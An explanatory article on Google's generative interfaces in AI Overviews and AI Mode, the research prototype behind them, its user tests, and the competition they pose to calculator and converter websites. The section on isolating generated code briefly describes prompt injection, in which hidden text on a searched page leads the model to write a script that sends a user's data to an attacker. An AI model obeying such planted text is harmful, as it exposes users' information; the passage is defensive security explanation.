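# Google's generated interfaces in AI Overviews and their effect on websites' tool pages

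## AI Overviews, AI Mode and the tools Google already offered

On 19 August 2026, Google said that generative UI had started to appear in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on its ordinary results page. With generative UI, an AI model writes an answer's layout and controls as well as its words. Two days later, *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (2026), an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, argued that these interfaces could take visitors away from websites whose calculators and converters rely on Google for traffic.

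Google's example in *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) is a search for "ph scale", which can now bring up an interactive visual inside an AI Overview. A follow-up request to plot citrus fruits on the scale leads to a more specialised version in AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface. Where Google's version appears matters a good deal to a website with its own pH tool, because Google shows people AI Overviews without their asking, whereas they have to go to AI Mode themselves.

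### How Google makes an AI Overview

An AI Overview is an answer written by Google's Gemini models and placed at or near the top of the results page, above most of the links. The feature began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience, and Google launched it to American users under its present name a year later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*. In the first week after that launch, one answer suggested using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, an idea that came from an old forum post.

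The model draws on web pages as well as its training, using two techniques that Google describes in its guidance for website owners. The first, "query fan-out", turns one query into several related ones and runs them at the same time. A question about a lawn full of weeds, for example, might set off searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. In the second, "retrieval-augmented generation" (also called grounding), Google's normal ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the search index, and the model composes its answer from them, with links to pages that support it. A page is eligible if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it (the short extract under a link), and the site's owner has not opted out.

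Websites therefore supply much of the material for an answer that appears above their own links. For a page of text, that material can be all the page has to offer. Grounding can also bring a calculator's formula and explanatory text into an AI Overview, but searchers can't run their own numbers in a written answer, so anyone who wanted to try six different interest rates still had a reason to click. Generative UI weakens that reason, which is why Search Engine Journal treats it as a new kind of competition.

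Google's *AI features and your website* tells site owners that AI Overviews appear only where they add something to ordinary search results, and that they often do not appear. In July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported estimates from two firms that track search results. Similarweb found an AI Overview on about 43% of queries, and Semrush on about 48%. A year earlier, the same site had reported figures between 13% and 20%. These figures include AI Overviews with only text and links, so they suggest how widely generated interfaces could spread but give little indication of how widely they have spread.

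Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off. Users can still reduce a results page to text links with the Web filter, but they have to select it after making the search.

### AI Mode, which people have to choose

AI Mode answers questions asked by text, voice or image with a written response and supporting links, rather than centring on a ranked list of links, and people can ask follow-up questions. According to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Mode* (2026), Google released it in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States, opened it to all American adults that May, and had expanded it to more than 200 countries and territories by October. Like AI Overviews, it uses query fan-out, and Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, has said that a single request can involve tens,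 hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries. Google warns site owners that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different answers and links in each.

Users choose to enter AI Mode by going to its dedicated web address, tapping a button after typing a question on the Google home page, or tapping a similar button in the Google app. A calculator generated there reaches people who have already decided to put their question to a model, whereas one generated in an AI Overview can reach someone who typed "loan calculator" into the ordinary search box and may fully intend to click on a website.

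In May 2026 Google joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) presented as one continuous experience, in which a person can go from a search with an AI Overview to a follow-up in AI Mode. On a phone, the user expands the Overview and types into a bar at the bottom, and the context of the first search carries over. Moving to AI Mode is still voluntary, but it takes much less effort than opening a separate product. This approach also seems to work. Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026) reported in December that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October, and that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

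At Google's developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode more than 1 billion (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). In July he repeated the AI Mode figure but gave no new one for AI Overviews (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). In October, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (EconoTimes, 2026) still used the May figure.

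Pichai did not define an active user. If an AI Overview only has to appear on someone's screen, the 2.5 billion includes people who scrolled past it, and the figure measures exposure more than use. PPC Land compares the 1 billion figure for AI Mode with data from Datos, which tracks the browsing of a panel of people and put AI Mode below 0.2% of desktop searches in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. The two figures can both be true, because someone who uses AI Mode once in a month and runs two hundred ordinary searches still counts as a monthly user, even though AI Mode accounts for only about half a percent of their searches. Google's count also includes phones and other countries. Nobody has reconciled the two figures, and Similarweb's 6.8% comes from a different dataset and a later month, so comparing it with the Datos figure does not show growth. On all of these numbers,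 AI Overviews are larger than AI Mode, and they are shown to people who came for a list of links.

### What a tool page is and how it earns money

A tool page is a web page whose main value is an interactive tool, such as a mortgage calculator, currency converter, body-mass-index checker or vocabulary quiz. Some websites consist almost entirely of tool pages, but more often the tool belongs to a larger business, such as a finance publisher with a section of calculators or a software company that offers a free file converter.

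Advertising is the simplest way to earn money from a tool page, and it suits tools because people who are adjusting numbers stay longer than people who glance at one. Referrals can earn more. A mortgage calculator can refer its user to a lender, which pays the site for the introduction because someone working out repayments on a particular sum is probably about to borrow it. Software companies tend to want sign-ups instead. Search Engine Journal describes free converters and graders (tools that score a visitor's website or text) as the start of a customer relationship, and warns that this first interaction could happen in a generated interface instead.

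The least obvious benefit of a free tool is the links it attracts. Other websites link to a useful calculator more readily than to a sales page, and Google's ranking systems treat links as evidence of a site's standing, so a free tool can help the site's money-making pages rank higher. Agencies have long sold tools to clients on this basis. A tool page can therefore be worth keeping even if it makes no money itself, but its owner may be slow to notice the damage if fewer people find it.

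For many tool pages, a visit begins with a search. Their income from Google is roughly the number of times Google shows the link, multiplied by the share of those showings that lead to a click, multiplied by the average income per visit. A tool on the results page can lower the share of showings that lead to a click, even if Google shows the link as often as before and in the same position.

### The calculators Google built itself

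Google has put its own tools on the results page for more than twenty years. Its staff built each of these widgets in advance for a fixed class of queries.

The calculator was the first of these tools. In August 2003, the education writer Downes (2003) noted in *Calculator* that Google's search box could now do sums, which he called "an odd use of billions of dollars worth of technology". According to Google's instructions, which he reproduced, the box could also evaluate the sine of 30 degrees, convert 100 miles into kilometres, and work with physical constants such as the mass of the earth. By 2005, Google also listed currency conversion among its search features.

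These early versions showed a result but gave the searcher nothing to press. In July 2012 Google added a 34-button scientific calculator, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Calculator Gets A Major Upgrade*, so a person who had searched for one sum could do others without leaving the page. 9to5Google's *Google adds 34-button scientific calculator to search results* reported that a converter for units such as inches and centimetres had arrived earlier that month, and that phones did not get the full calculator. From then on, Google's results page could do the job of a tool page, at least on a desktop computer.

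Google added these tools slowly. The archive of Search Engine Roundtable, a news site that follows Google's changes closely, lists geometry problems in March 2014, a mortgage calculator in December 2014, and formulas alongside unit conversions in October 2018. The mortgage calculator is the most commercially significant of these because lenders pay to reach people who are pricing a loan, whereas unit conversion makes little money.

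The effect of these widgets on competing websites is much harder to establish, because published before-and-after counts of visits to calculator or converter sites are difficult to find for any of the launches. In 2026, more than eleven years after Google's mortgage calculator appeared, Search Engine Journal still described finance sites with payment calculators as businesses with search traffic to lose, so the widgets evidently did not eliminate such sites. They may still have taken a large part of the category's traffic, since the survival of some sites doesn't show how much others lost.

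### Widgets, templates and interfaces written from nothing

Tool pages survived partly because Google's calculator failed to recognise some queries it could have answered. In *Google calculator*, a complaint from the calculator's first weeks, the programmer Batchelder wanted to know how many tablespoons are in a cup. As an experienced searcher, he left out the small words and typed "tablespoon cup conversion". The calculator could do that conversion but did not recognise the phrasing, so he got ordinary search results.

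Better recognition of language can cure that particular failure. A deeper limit lies in the widget itself, whose makers fixed its inputs and its arithmetic before anyone typed a query. The mortgage calculation shows where the limit falls. For a loan of *P* at a monthly interest rate *r* over *n* months, the level monthly payment is

*M* = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

The monthly payment on a 30-year, $300,000 loan at 6% annual interest is about $1,799. A prebuilt widget with boxes for the loan amount, rate and term calculates the payment correctly for any user, at almost no cost per search.

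A template could handle a searcher who wants to compare a 30-year loan with a 15-year one. A designer fixes the template's form, such as two loans side by side with a chart beneath, and leaves slots that a model fills after reading the query. Here the model enters 360 months in one column and 180 in the other, and the page shows monthly payments of $1,799 and $2,532. Templates cover many more queries than widgets because the same empty comparison can hold two phones or two diets, but the designer still determines their controls and logic.

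Now suppose the searcher will finish paying for a car in five years, plans to put an extra $200 a month towards the mortgage from then on, and wants to know when the mortgage will end. The formula above no longer works, because the payment changes partway through. A program has to go month by month, multiplying the balance by 1.005 and subtracting the payment, which rises by $200 after month 60, until the balance reaches zero. This takes a little over 25 years. The searcher can't enter this condition in a widget that has no box for later overpayments, or in a template whose designer didn't think of them. A model that writes the interface from scratch can include the month-by-month loop and a slider for the date on which the extra payments start.

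Overpayment is common enough that many mortgage websites have a box for it, and tool pages have typically served needs like this. Google's engineers had reason to build a widget only where very many people asked nearly the same thing, so websites covered the narrower cases, one page at a time. Google says that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one. Longer queries create more narrow cases, since each added condition requires another box that somebody would have had to foresee. No collection of prebuilt tools and forms can cover them all, but an interface generated after the query arrives can be built around the conditions in that query.

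Google can test a prebuilt calculator thoroughly before releasing it, and the calculator then gives everyone the same answer. A generated interface is new code each time, and the person who asked for it may be the first to run it. The old converter is therefore still better for a query like "100 feet to inches".

Besides its 2014 mortgage calculator widget, Google has demonstrated a generated calculator in AI Mode that compares loan terms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026). The article adds that generative UI usually produces a custom layout and only sometimes a working tool. The distinction between filling in a template and writing an interface from scratch may also be blurred in practice. In its list of announcements from May 2026, Google promised a format built "completely custom, on the fly", then in the next item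 described "assembling components" such as tables, graphs and simulations. A model that arranges ready-made graphs in a new layout does some of both, and Google's descriptions don't specify how much of any given interface the model writes itself.

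## November 2025: how Google's system writes an interface for one query

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, then its most capable AI model, along with a system in which the model answers a single query by writing a complete web page for it. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) at Google Research introduced the system that day in a blog post, *Generative UI*. Their paper, also called *Generative UI* (2026), gives more detail, and its appendix reproduces about 3,000 words of instructions that the team gave the model in an early research prototype. The version in Google Search may work differently, and Google has published much less about it.

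The team built the system around Gemini 3 Pro and added three parts. A server lets the model use tools such as web search and image generation. System instructions, which the model receives before the query, set the goal and the rules. Small programs called post-processors then fix common errors in the model's output. The result is one web page written in HTML for content and structure, CSS for appearance, and JavaScript for anything that moves or responds.

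The prototype's instructions include the query "ant colony" as an example. The paper doesn't show a finished page for it, but the instructions are detailed enough to work out what should happen to the query at each stage.

### What the model reads before the query

Most of the 3,000 words deal with technical matters such as page formats and image addresses. A "core philosophy", six worked examples and a planning procedure come before these. At the end, the system fills in the date and, for users who share it, an estimated location.

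The core philosophy starts with a rule to build an interactive application first, even when a line of text would answer the query. Someone who asks for the time in Tel Aviv should get a working clock. For "ant colony", the prototype's model has to build a two-dimensional simulation in which ants move and forage, whereas most chatbots would write several paragraphs on queens, workers and nests. The simulation must include sliders or buttons for things like the number of ants and food sources, and figures or graphs that change as it runs. Because the model builds a tool even when the user didn't ask for one, the generated interface can compete with an encyclopaedia article as well as with an existing ant simulator.

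Another rule requires the model to search before it states facts. It must search when a query concerns a particular person, place, organisation or event, or asks for dates, statistics or current information. The search results must support every factual claim on the page, and the model must check anything that may have changed recently, such as a person's job title, against the latest news. The rule addresses a weakness of language models, which can state false or outdated information as fluently as true information.

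The instructions also forbid placeholders, which are parts that look finished but don't work or aren't real, such as a "Save" button that saves nothing or a chart of made-up figures. Programmers often put these in early drafts, and a model trained on their code is liable to do the same. The model must delete any control it can't make work. It must also collect its data before designing the page, so that it doesn't plan a chart it has no numbers for. The blanket ban on simulated data seems to conflict with simulating an ant colony, but a later line permits "self-contained data/logic" where outside data doesn't apply.

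The other worked examples show how much the researchers wanted the model to build from a short request. For a visitor to Singapore who wants a jogging route of up to 10 kilometres, the model should look up the hotel's coordinates and nearby sights, then draw one to three routes on a map that the visitor can switch between. For "barack obama family" it should build a family tree or a timeline. The examples and the philosophy evidently help, since people who compared the results preferred pages made with them.

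### Planning the page

The model plans the page in seven steps that the user doesn't see. It interprets the query and any earlier conversation, decides whether it needs to search, and picks a kind of application. Next it defines what the application will do and plans the content, including any characters' backstories. It then lists the facts and pictures it needs and runs its searches. Some searches depend on the results of others. For example, if a user is travelling to a conference, the model should find out where the conference is and then search for that place. Finally, it lists about twelve possible features, such as controls, charts and other displays, discards the weak or unverified ones, and builds the rest.

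The model could probably plan a bare simulation of an ant colony without searching, because an ant colony is not a named person, place or organisation. A caption about how many ants live in a typical nest would require a search, because that is a statistic. Besides the controls in the instructions, the model might list a pause button, a speed control, a display of scent trails and a graph of the food collected. It would have to leave out a live view of a real nest, because it has no source for one.

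The researchers don't explain why they chose twelve. A long list probably makes the model go beyond its first idea, and the instruction to keep every good feature leads to full pages. That may suit someone exploring a subject, but someone who wants a single figure has to look through more than they would with a plain calculator.

### Facts for the model, pictures for the browser

The server can pass a tool's results to the model, which improves the quality of the page, or send them straight to the user's browser, which is more efficient.

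The model needs facts from web search to write a sentence about the size of ant colonies or choose a suitable chart, but pictures in the prototype go straight to the browser without the model seeing them. Wherever a picture belongs, the model writes an address on the server that contains a short description, then continues with the code without waiting for the picture. When the browser requests that address, the server either generates a picture or finds one through image search.

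It therefore can't detect when a picture is wrong, and several of the instructions compensate for this. According to them, pictures from image search arrive as small thumbnails, which blur if the page enlarges them, and no picture has a transparent background. The image generator has no access to the query or the other pictures on the page, so in one worked example, a children's graphic novel about an alien who makes friends, the model has to repeat the alien's full description (green, three eyes, silver clothes) in every request that includes the character. Otherwise the alien could change from one panel to the next.

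For each picture, the model also has to choose whether to generate it or search for one. It should generate general scenes and world-famous landmarks, and search for named people, particular products and lesser-known places, because a plausible invention of these would mislead the user. It would generate a decorative drawing of ants, for example. The moving ants don't need to be generated or searched for, because the page's own code draws them.

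Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, has two experimental formats that get their images in different ways. According to Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*, "dynamic view" writes a custom interface and can generate images for it, which count towards the user's daily limit. "Visual layout", a magazine-style page, uses existing images from approved web sources, which don't count towards the limit.

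### From the plan to a running page

After planning, the model writes the whole page in one go, between two markers that show the system where the code starts and ends. It styles the page with Tailwind, a widely used library of ready-made design rules, and puts its own CSS and JavaScript in the same file. The layout has to adapt to phones, tablets and desktop screens.

The instructions leave the ants' behaviour to the model, but a simple program would be enough. It stores a position (*x*, *y*) and a direction *θ* for each ant. Many times a second, it moves every ant forward by a small distance *d*:

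*x* becomes *x* + *d* cos *θ*, and *y* becomes *y* + *d* sin *θ*

After each move, the program turns the ant slightly at random and checks whether it has reached any food. An ant that has found food heads back to the nest, and when it arrives, the program adds one to the total and extends the graph. The program then redraws the scene. Moving the slider for the number of ants adds ants to the list or removes them.

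All of this happens on the user's own device. Once the page has loaded, the user can keep moving the slider without Google's model having to generate anything more. In a text chat, the model has to write a new answer to every question like "what if there were twice as many ants?" With a generated interface, the user waits mostly at the start, often for a minute or more in the research system.

A follow-up request does go back to the model. If the user asks for a spider that hunts the ants, the model should modify the existing simulation, but it has to write out the full page again, including the unchanged parts.

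### How post-processors repair the code

Before the page reaches the user, the system passes it through the post-processors. Leviathan and colleagues list nine from the early prototype:

| Problem in the model's page | What the post-processor does |
|---|---|
| A dummy access key, with which a service such as Google Maps won't work | Inserts the real key |
| Errors that only appear when the page runs in the user's browser | Adds code that detects and reports them |
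| JavaScript errors that arise from parsing the model's output | Corrects the JavaScript |
| Missing Tailwind directives, which cause CSS errors | Fixes the CSS |
| Tailwind rules that depend on one another in a circle | Removes the circular dependency |
| Characters, such as quotation marks, that a browser could misread inside an HTML attribute | Rewrites them in a safe form |
| Source citations that the model has put in the middle of JavaScript | Removes the citations |
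| Common mistakes in the use of maps and similar services | Corrects them |
| Icons and other files that the model has made up | Repairs the faulty references |

Several of these faults are peculiar to language models. A human programmer rarely puts a citation in the middle of a program, but a model that has been told to support its facts might. If it looked up the size of an ant colony and left a citation marker in the code that moves the ants, the browser could reject the whole script, and the user would see an empty box until the marker was removed.

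The nine programs mostly make sure that the page runs, and none of them checks whether its contents are correct. A simulation in which the ants walk away from food or a loan calculator with the wrong formula would pass if the code had no technical errors. Leviathan and colleagues also mention post-processors for "page analysis", but don't explain what these examine. In the published prototype, a tool's accuracy depends almost entirely on the model following its instructions and getting the logic right the first time.

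### What a page from the prototype can't do

The prototype's instructions ban browser storage, which websites normally use to keep information on a visitor's device between visits. An ant simulation hardly needs it, but a savings planner would lose its user's figures as soon as the user closed or reloaded the page, and a habit tracker, which needs records from earlier days, would be useless. Numbers the user has typed in are also likely to disappear after a follow-up request, because the model writes a new page each time and the old page can't store anything for the new one to use.

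The page's code also isn't allowed to access or control any page that surrounds it. If Google displays a generated tool inside a page of search results, the tool can't read those results, fill in a form elsewhere on the screen, or redirect the whole window to another address. A price comparison tool, for example, couldn't collect prices from the shopping links beside it, so the model would have to find the prices first and write them into the tool.

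The prototype's pages can load almost no external files either. Web developers usually load existing code for difficult jobs such as drawing three-dimensional scenes or converting video, but these pages can load only Tailwind, the sound library Tone.js if they need music or sound effects, and, judging by the Singapore example, Google Maps. The model has to write everything else itself. It can easily write code for a few hundred ants moving on a flat surface, but a video converter normally relies on a huge amount of specialised code that no model will rewrite for one query.

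The model looks up facts before it writes the page, and the instructions describe no way for the finished page to fetch new ones. A currency converter made this way would keep the exchange rate it started with. But one line of the instructions suggests a weather display with a refresh button, so the prototype may have had a source of live data that the published text leaves out.

### Why generated code needs isolating

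Browsers generally give a script the same access as the page that contains it. A script placed directly in a page where the user has logged in can read that page's contents and may be able to act on the user's behalf. Website owners accept this risk for code their own staff have checked, but nobody checks a generated interface before it runs.

The code could do harm by accident, for example by overwriting part of the page around it. An attacker could also cause harm deliberately by hiding text in a web page that the model reads while it searches and then treats as an instruction. This technique, known as prompt injection, could lead the model to write a script that copies a user's information to the attacker. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?*, a guide for businesses, calls this "UI injection" and warns that interfaces made from raw code carry significant security risks.

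The guide suggests having the model send data instead of code. With Google's A2UI toolkit, for example, the model describes an interface made of components such as cards and lists, and the application draws it using components its developers have already approved. This leaves attackers far fewer options but, as with a template, the application could show an ant simulation only if someone had already built one. Google's research system can build anything, but at greater risk, so isolation is essential.

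Web pages usually isolate code by putting it in an iframe, a frame that displays one page inside another, and turning on the frame's "sandbox" setting. Under the standard in WHATWG's *The iframe element*, the browser then treats the contents as if they came from their own separate website. It also disables scripts and forms, and stops links in the frame from opening pages elsewhere in the window. The host page can lift individual restrictions, so for a generated calculator, which needs its scripts, it would allow scripts and keep the separation.

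Kinlan's *&lt;generate-html&gt; Web Component* applies this method to small applications written by AI models. The component places the generated code in one sandboxed frame inside another. The outer frame handles all communication with the host page, and the generated code can't reach the host's data or secret keys for calling the model.

Google has its own methods for displaying untrusted content, such as web pages uploaded by users. Dworken's *Securely hosting user data in modern web applications* describes one that gives each piece of content a random address on a separate domain and displays it in a sandboxed frame. Older methods put everybody's uploads on a single separate domain, which protected the main site but allowed one malicious upload to attack another. Góra and Guðmundsson's *Securely Rendering Untrusted Web Content* (2025) likewise proposes a unique origin, in effect a separate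 website, for every piece of content. These methods would suit generated interfaces well, but Google's announcements of generative UI in Search don't describe how Google isolates the interfaces.

The prototype's bans on storage and on access to the surrounding page would make sense if its pages ran in a sandboxed frame, where a browser normally blocks both. A tool that relied on either would break, so the bans would mainly prevent faulty pages, while the browser provided the security. Instructions alone would be a poor defence, because an attacker could manipulate the model into ignoring them.

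### How AI Mode decides whether to add a tool

The prototype's instructions always call for a tool, but AI Mode builds one only for some queries. Reid (2025), who heads Google Search, writes in *Google Search with Gemini 3* that the model analyses the question and creates a layout from elements such as images, tables and grids. It also codes a simulation or tool when it "detects that an interactive tool will help you better understand the topic". Reid's example is a simulation of three bodies under one another's gravity.

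Google has said little about how the model makes this judgement. Some of its guidance became public in December 2025, when Robby Stein and Rhiannon Bell, who lead product and design for Google Search, appeared on a company podcast. PPC Land's *Google deploys Gemini 3 in search with model designed interfaces* reported Stein as saying that the team can tell the model to consider a graph for certain kinds of information, and give it a graphing library and a set of styles. The model doesn't have to follow this guidance, whereas Google's unit converter appears for a fixed class of queries. When generative UI reached AI Overviews in August 2026, Search Engine Journal noted that Google still hadn't said what types of query would trigger it. The owner of a tool page therefore can't look up whether Google will generate a rival for a particular search. Users of AI Mode have more control because, as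 Verma points out, they can describe the tool they want.

Stein also said on the podcast that early on the model would make "a crazy page" and that every page looked different. This matters more in a search engine than in a research prototype, because people expect to find things in the same place each time. In response, Bell's designers wrote what she called "design rationale system instructions". Under these, for example, the model must consider whether a piece of information is primary or secondary before choosing its size. Leviathan and colleagues had found that this sort of guidance works. When they replaced a short passage on style with detailed rules about colours and fonts, the model produced pages that looked alike, with generated pictures and icons to match. Bell said the team was still working out how to evaluate the designs and was considering a separate set of instructions for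 checking their visual quality.

Google has since moved further from the published prototype. According to PPC Land's *AI Mode*, a faster model, Gemini 3 Flash, became the default in AI Mode in December 2025, and Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it in May 2026. In *A new era for AI Search*, Google said it was also bringing Antigravity, its system for AI coding agents, into Search. It promised trackers and dashboards that users could return to week after week, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. A fitness tracker, for example, has to save its user's progress, which the pages in the 2025 prototype could not do.

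## Google's tests of generated interfaces against websites

When Google launched generative UI in November 2025, it also published a user test. In the best-known result, people preferred a generated interface to the top page in Google's search results 90% of the time. Search Engine Journal later used this figure in its argument about tool pages. The test used Gemini 3 and older models, so the results apply to the technology as of late 2025.

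### How Google ran the comparison

Leviathan and colleagues prepared five answers to each prompt. Three were a generated interface, a web page that a paid developer had built for that prompt, and the top Google search result. The other two were ordinary chatbot answers, one in plain text and one in Markdown, a simple format that adds headings, tables and bold type.

Raters saw two of the five at a time and chose the left one, the right one or "neutral". Two raters judged each pair. The researchers loaded everything in advance, so the raters didn't have to wait for pages to generate. Other people had written the questions.

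The researchers used two sets of prompts. For the first, they drew 100 at random from LMArena, a website where people send a message to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. One of the remaining prompts was a request for a good potato soup recipe. For the second set, they chose 100 "information-seeking" prompts themselves, including "Marie Curie", "how to make a good homemade pizza crust with a regular oven" and "Which phone is the best?"

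### The pages that developers built

Google collected the developers' pages in a dataset called PAGEN so that other researchers could run the same comparison. The team approached 34 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, and 18 accepted. They each built 5 to 20 pages, for $100 to $130 a page, and typically spent three to five hours on a page.

The developers' brief asked for a highly interactive single page with two to five sections, more pictures than text and no dummy features. The team refused to answer questions about what a prompt meant, so the developers had to interpret prompts without clarification, as the model does. They could use AI tools, and some said they had. PAGEN therefore shows what a competent freelancer can do in an afternoon, possibly with AI's help. A finance publisher that has corrected and improved its mortgage calculator for ten years has put far more work into it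 than these developers put into a page.

The developers' brief also closely resembles the model's own instructions, so both were working towards much the same idea of a good page. Each had to satisfy a single prompt, whereas the owner of an ordinary website has to serve visitors from hundreds of related searches and usually also has to fit in advertising.

### What the raters preferred

The table shows how often raters preferred the generated interface, followed by how often they preferred the alternative. The remaining judgments were ties.

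| Generated interface against | LMArena prompts | Information-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's page | 35.3% to 50.0% | 30.0% to 55.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% to 6.7% | 73.5% to 19.0% |
| Markdown answer | 82.8% to 13.9% | 90.5% to 6.5% |
| Plain-text answer | 97.0% to 3.0% | 95.5% to 3.5% |

The 90% comes from the LMArena set. Many chatbot messages have no obvious counterpart on the web, so the top search result may be a poor match for them. The information-seeking prompts look more like what people type into a search engine, and on those the websites lost less often and won almost three times as often as on the LMArena set. The 73.5% figure is therefore more relevant to website owners, although Google's researchers picked the prompts. They also wrote the model's instructions, which overlap slightly with the prompts. The instructions include a worked example about a visitor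 to Singapore, and one of the test prompts is about a trip there.

The paper's summary describes the generated interfaces as at least comparable to the experts' pages in 50% of cases. That figure is for the LMArena prompts, where the generated interface won 35.3% of judgments and tied in 14.7%. On the information-seeking prompts, wins and ties total 44.5%. By the same count, the experts' pages were at least comparable to the generated interfaces in 64.7% of cases on the LMArena prompts and 70% on the information-seeking prompts.

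The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen wrote in *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro* that users preferred the human design 56% of the time and the AI design 43%. He was writing about the paper that Google released on launch day, and his figures match neither set of results in the paper's current tables.

Nielsen also argued that human design should be measured by the top search result, because nobody can afford to have a designer make a new page for every query. That comparison fairly reflects a searcher's choice, but it makes the 90% figure a poor guide to how well AI designs pages, because the freelancers' pages beat the top search result by almost the same margin (91.1% to 6.7% on the LMArena prompts and 79% to 4% on the others). Much of the generated interface's advantage over websites seems to come from being made for the exact prompt, in a style that raters liked. The model can make such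 a page for any query without anyone paying a freelancer $100.

Academic research supports Google's finding that people prefer generated interfaces to chatbot answers. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported an improvement in human preference of up to 72% over conversational answers. The 2025 preprint reported a win rate of 84% against answers from Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, which is close to Google's 82.8% against Markdown. A few participants preferred the chatbot because they already knew how to use one.

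### What the Elo scores add

Leviathan and colleagues also converted the raters' choices into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. Each format gets a single score, and the gap *D* between two formats predicts the share of comparisons that the higher-scoring one should win:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

On the LMArena prompts, generated interfaces scored 1736.2 and top search results 1352.2, a gap of 384 points. Dividing 384 by 400 gives 0.96, and 10^(−0.96) is about 0.11, so *E* is 1 / 1.11, or about 90%. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the raters gave generated interfaces 92%, close to the predicted 90%.

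The scores predict raters' choices less accurately on the information-seeking prompts. Generated interfaces scored 1727.3 and websites 1424.3, a gap of 303 points that predicts an 85% share for generated interfaces. Their actual share was 77%, with ties split evenly.

The likely reason is that the strength of websites varies by prompt, whereas Elo scores treat a format as equally strong on every prompt. "Which phone is the best?" leads to professional reviewers who have tested dozens of phones, but probably no page on the web was written for "help me teach the relationship between slope and tangent using puppy growth". A format that is excellent on some prompts and useless on others will beat strong opponents more often, and weak ones less often, than its average suggests. Websites won 23% of comparisons with generated interfaces, where their score predicted 15%, and only 73% with plain text,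 where it predicted 84%.

Direct comparisons are better evidence than the single score, which can put two formats in the wrong order. On the LMArena prompts, Markdown answers scored 85 points higher than websites from the top search results, but raters who saw the two side by side preferred the websites, by 52.2% to 44.4%.

### How much could be chance

With two raters per pair, each percentage rests on about 200 judgments or slightly fewer. The 90% fits 162 wins, 12 losses and 6 ties out of 180. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent judgments, the 95% margin of error is roughly

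1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is 4 percentage points for the 90% and 6 points for the 73.5%. But the judgments are not fully independent, because two raters looked at each pair of pages. If they always agreed, the second rater would add no information, and the margins would grow to about 6 and 9 points. The true figures for prompts like these probably lie between 84% and 96% in the first set and between 65% and 82% in the second. Chance can't explain why websites did so much better on the second set, and the margins are too small to reverse the result in either set.

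The comparison with the developers is closer. The developers led by 15 points on the LMArena prompts, but the margin of error is 13 to 19 points, depending on how much the raters agreed, so the lead could be due to chance. Their 25.5-point lead on the information-seeking prompts exceeds its margin of error of 12 to 17 points and is almost certainly not due to chance.

The margins of error don't account for how the prompts and raters were chosen. A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the margins but provide no more evidence about people who search for a loan calculator.

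### Older models and shorter instructions

In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the same task to five Gemini models. The Elo scores below are relative only to the other models, so they can't be compared with the scores for websites.

| Model | Elo, LMArena | Output errors | Elo, information-seeking | Output errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1706.7 | 0% | 1739.3 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1653.6 | 0% | 1578.5 | 0% |
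| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1623.9 | 0% | 1577.7 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1332.9 | 29% | 1361.8 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1183.0 | 60% | 1242.7 | 1% |

Leviathan and colleagues conclude that generative UI is an "emergent" ability, meaning one that appears only in sufficiently capable models. Error rates on the LMArena prompts support this, falling from 60% and 29% with the 2.0 models to zero with the 2.5 models. But on the information-seeking prompts, even the 2.0 models hardly ever failed. Gemini 3 then produced pages that people liked better. By the Elo formula, its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro amounts to winning 58% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 72% on the other.

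Even with no errors in 92 pages, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. According to the paper, JavaScript, CSS and HTML errors "can occasionally occur".

The team also tested how much the 3,000 words of instructions mattered. On the LMArena prompts, pages made with the full instructions scored 1553, while pages made with a minimal version, which explained only how to obtain images and produce valid HTML, scored 1496. By the formula, the full version should win about 58% of comparisons with the minimal one. Most of the ability therefore comes from the model, and a competitor with an equally good model could make pages nearly as good with a few lines of instructions.

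Pages made with the long instructions minus the core philosophy and its examples scored lowest, at 1451, below those made with the minimal version. The order was the same for the information-seeking prompts. The researchers don't explain why. Perhaps the model concentrates on the technical rules when it gets thousands of words of them and no statement of what the page is for.

### The wait that the raters didn't have

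The research system often took a minute or two to generate a page. Streaming, which lets people start using a page before the model has finished it, cut that wait by about half. Even 30 seconds is a long time in a search engine, where competing websites usually open within a few seconds. Google's raters never had to choose between waiting for a generated interface and opening a website sooner.

Other researchers report similar delays. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a system that rewrote whole web pages took one to five minutes per page and used about 220,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per session. The paper calls waits this long a step backwards for someone using a screen reader to browse quickly.

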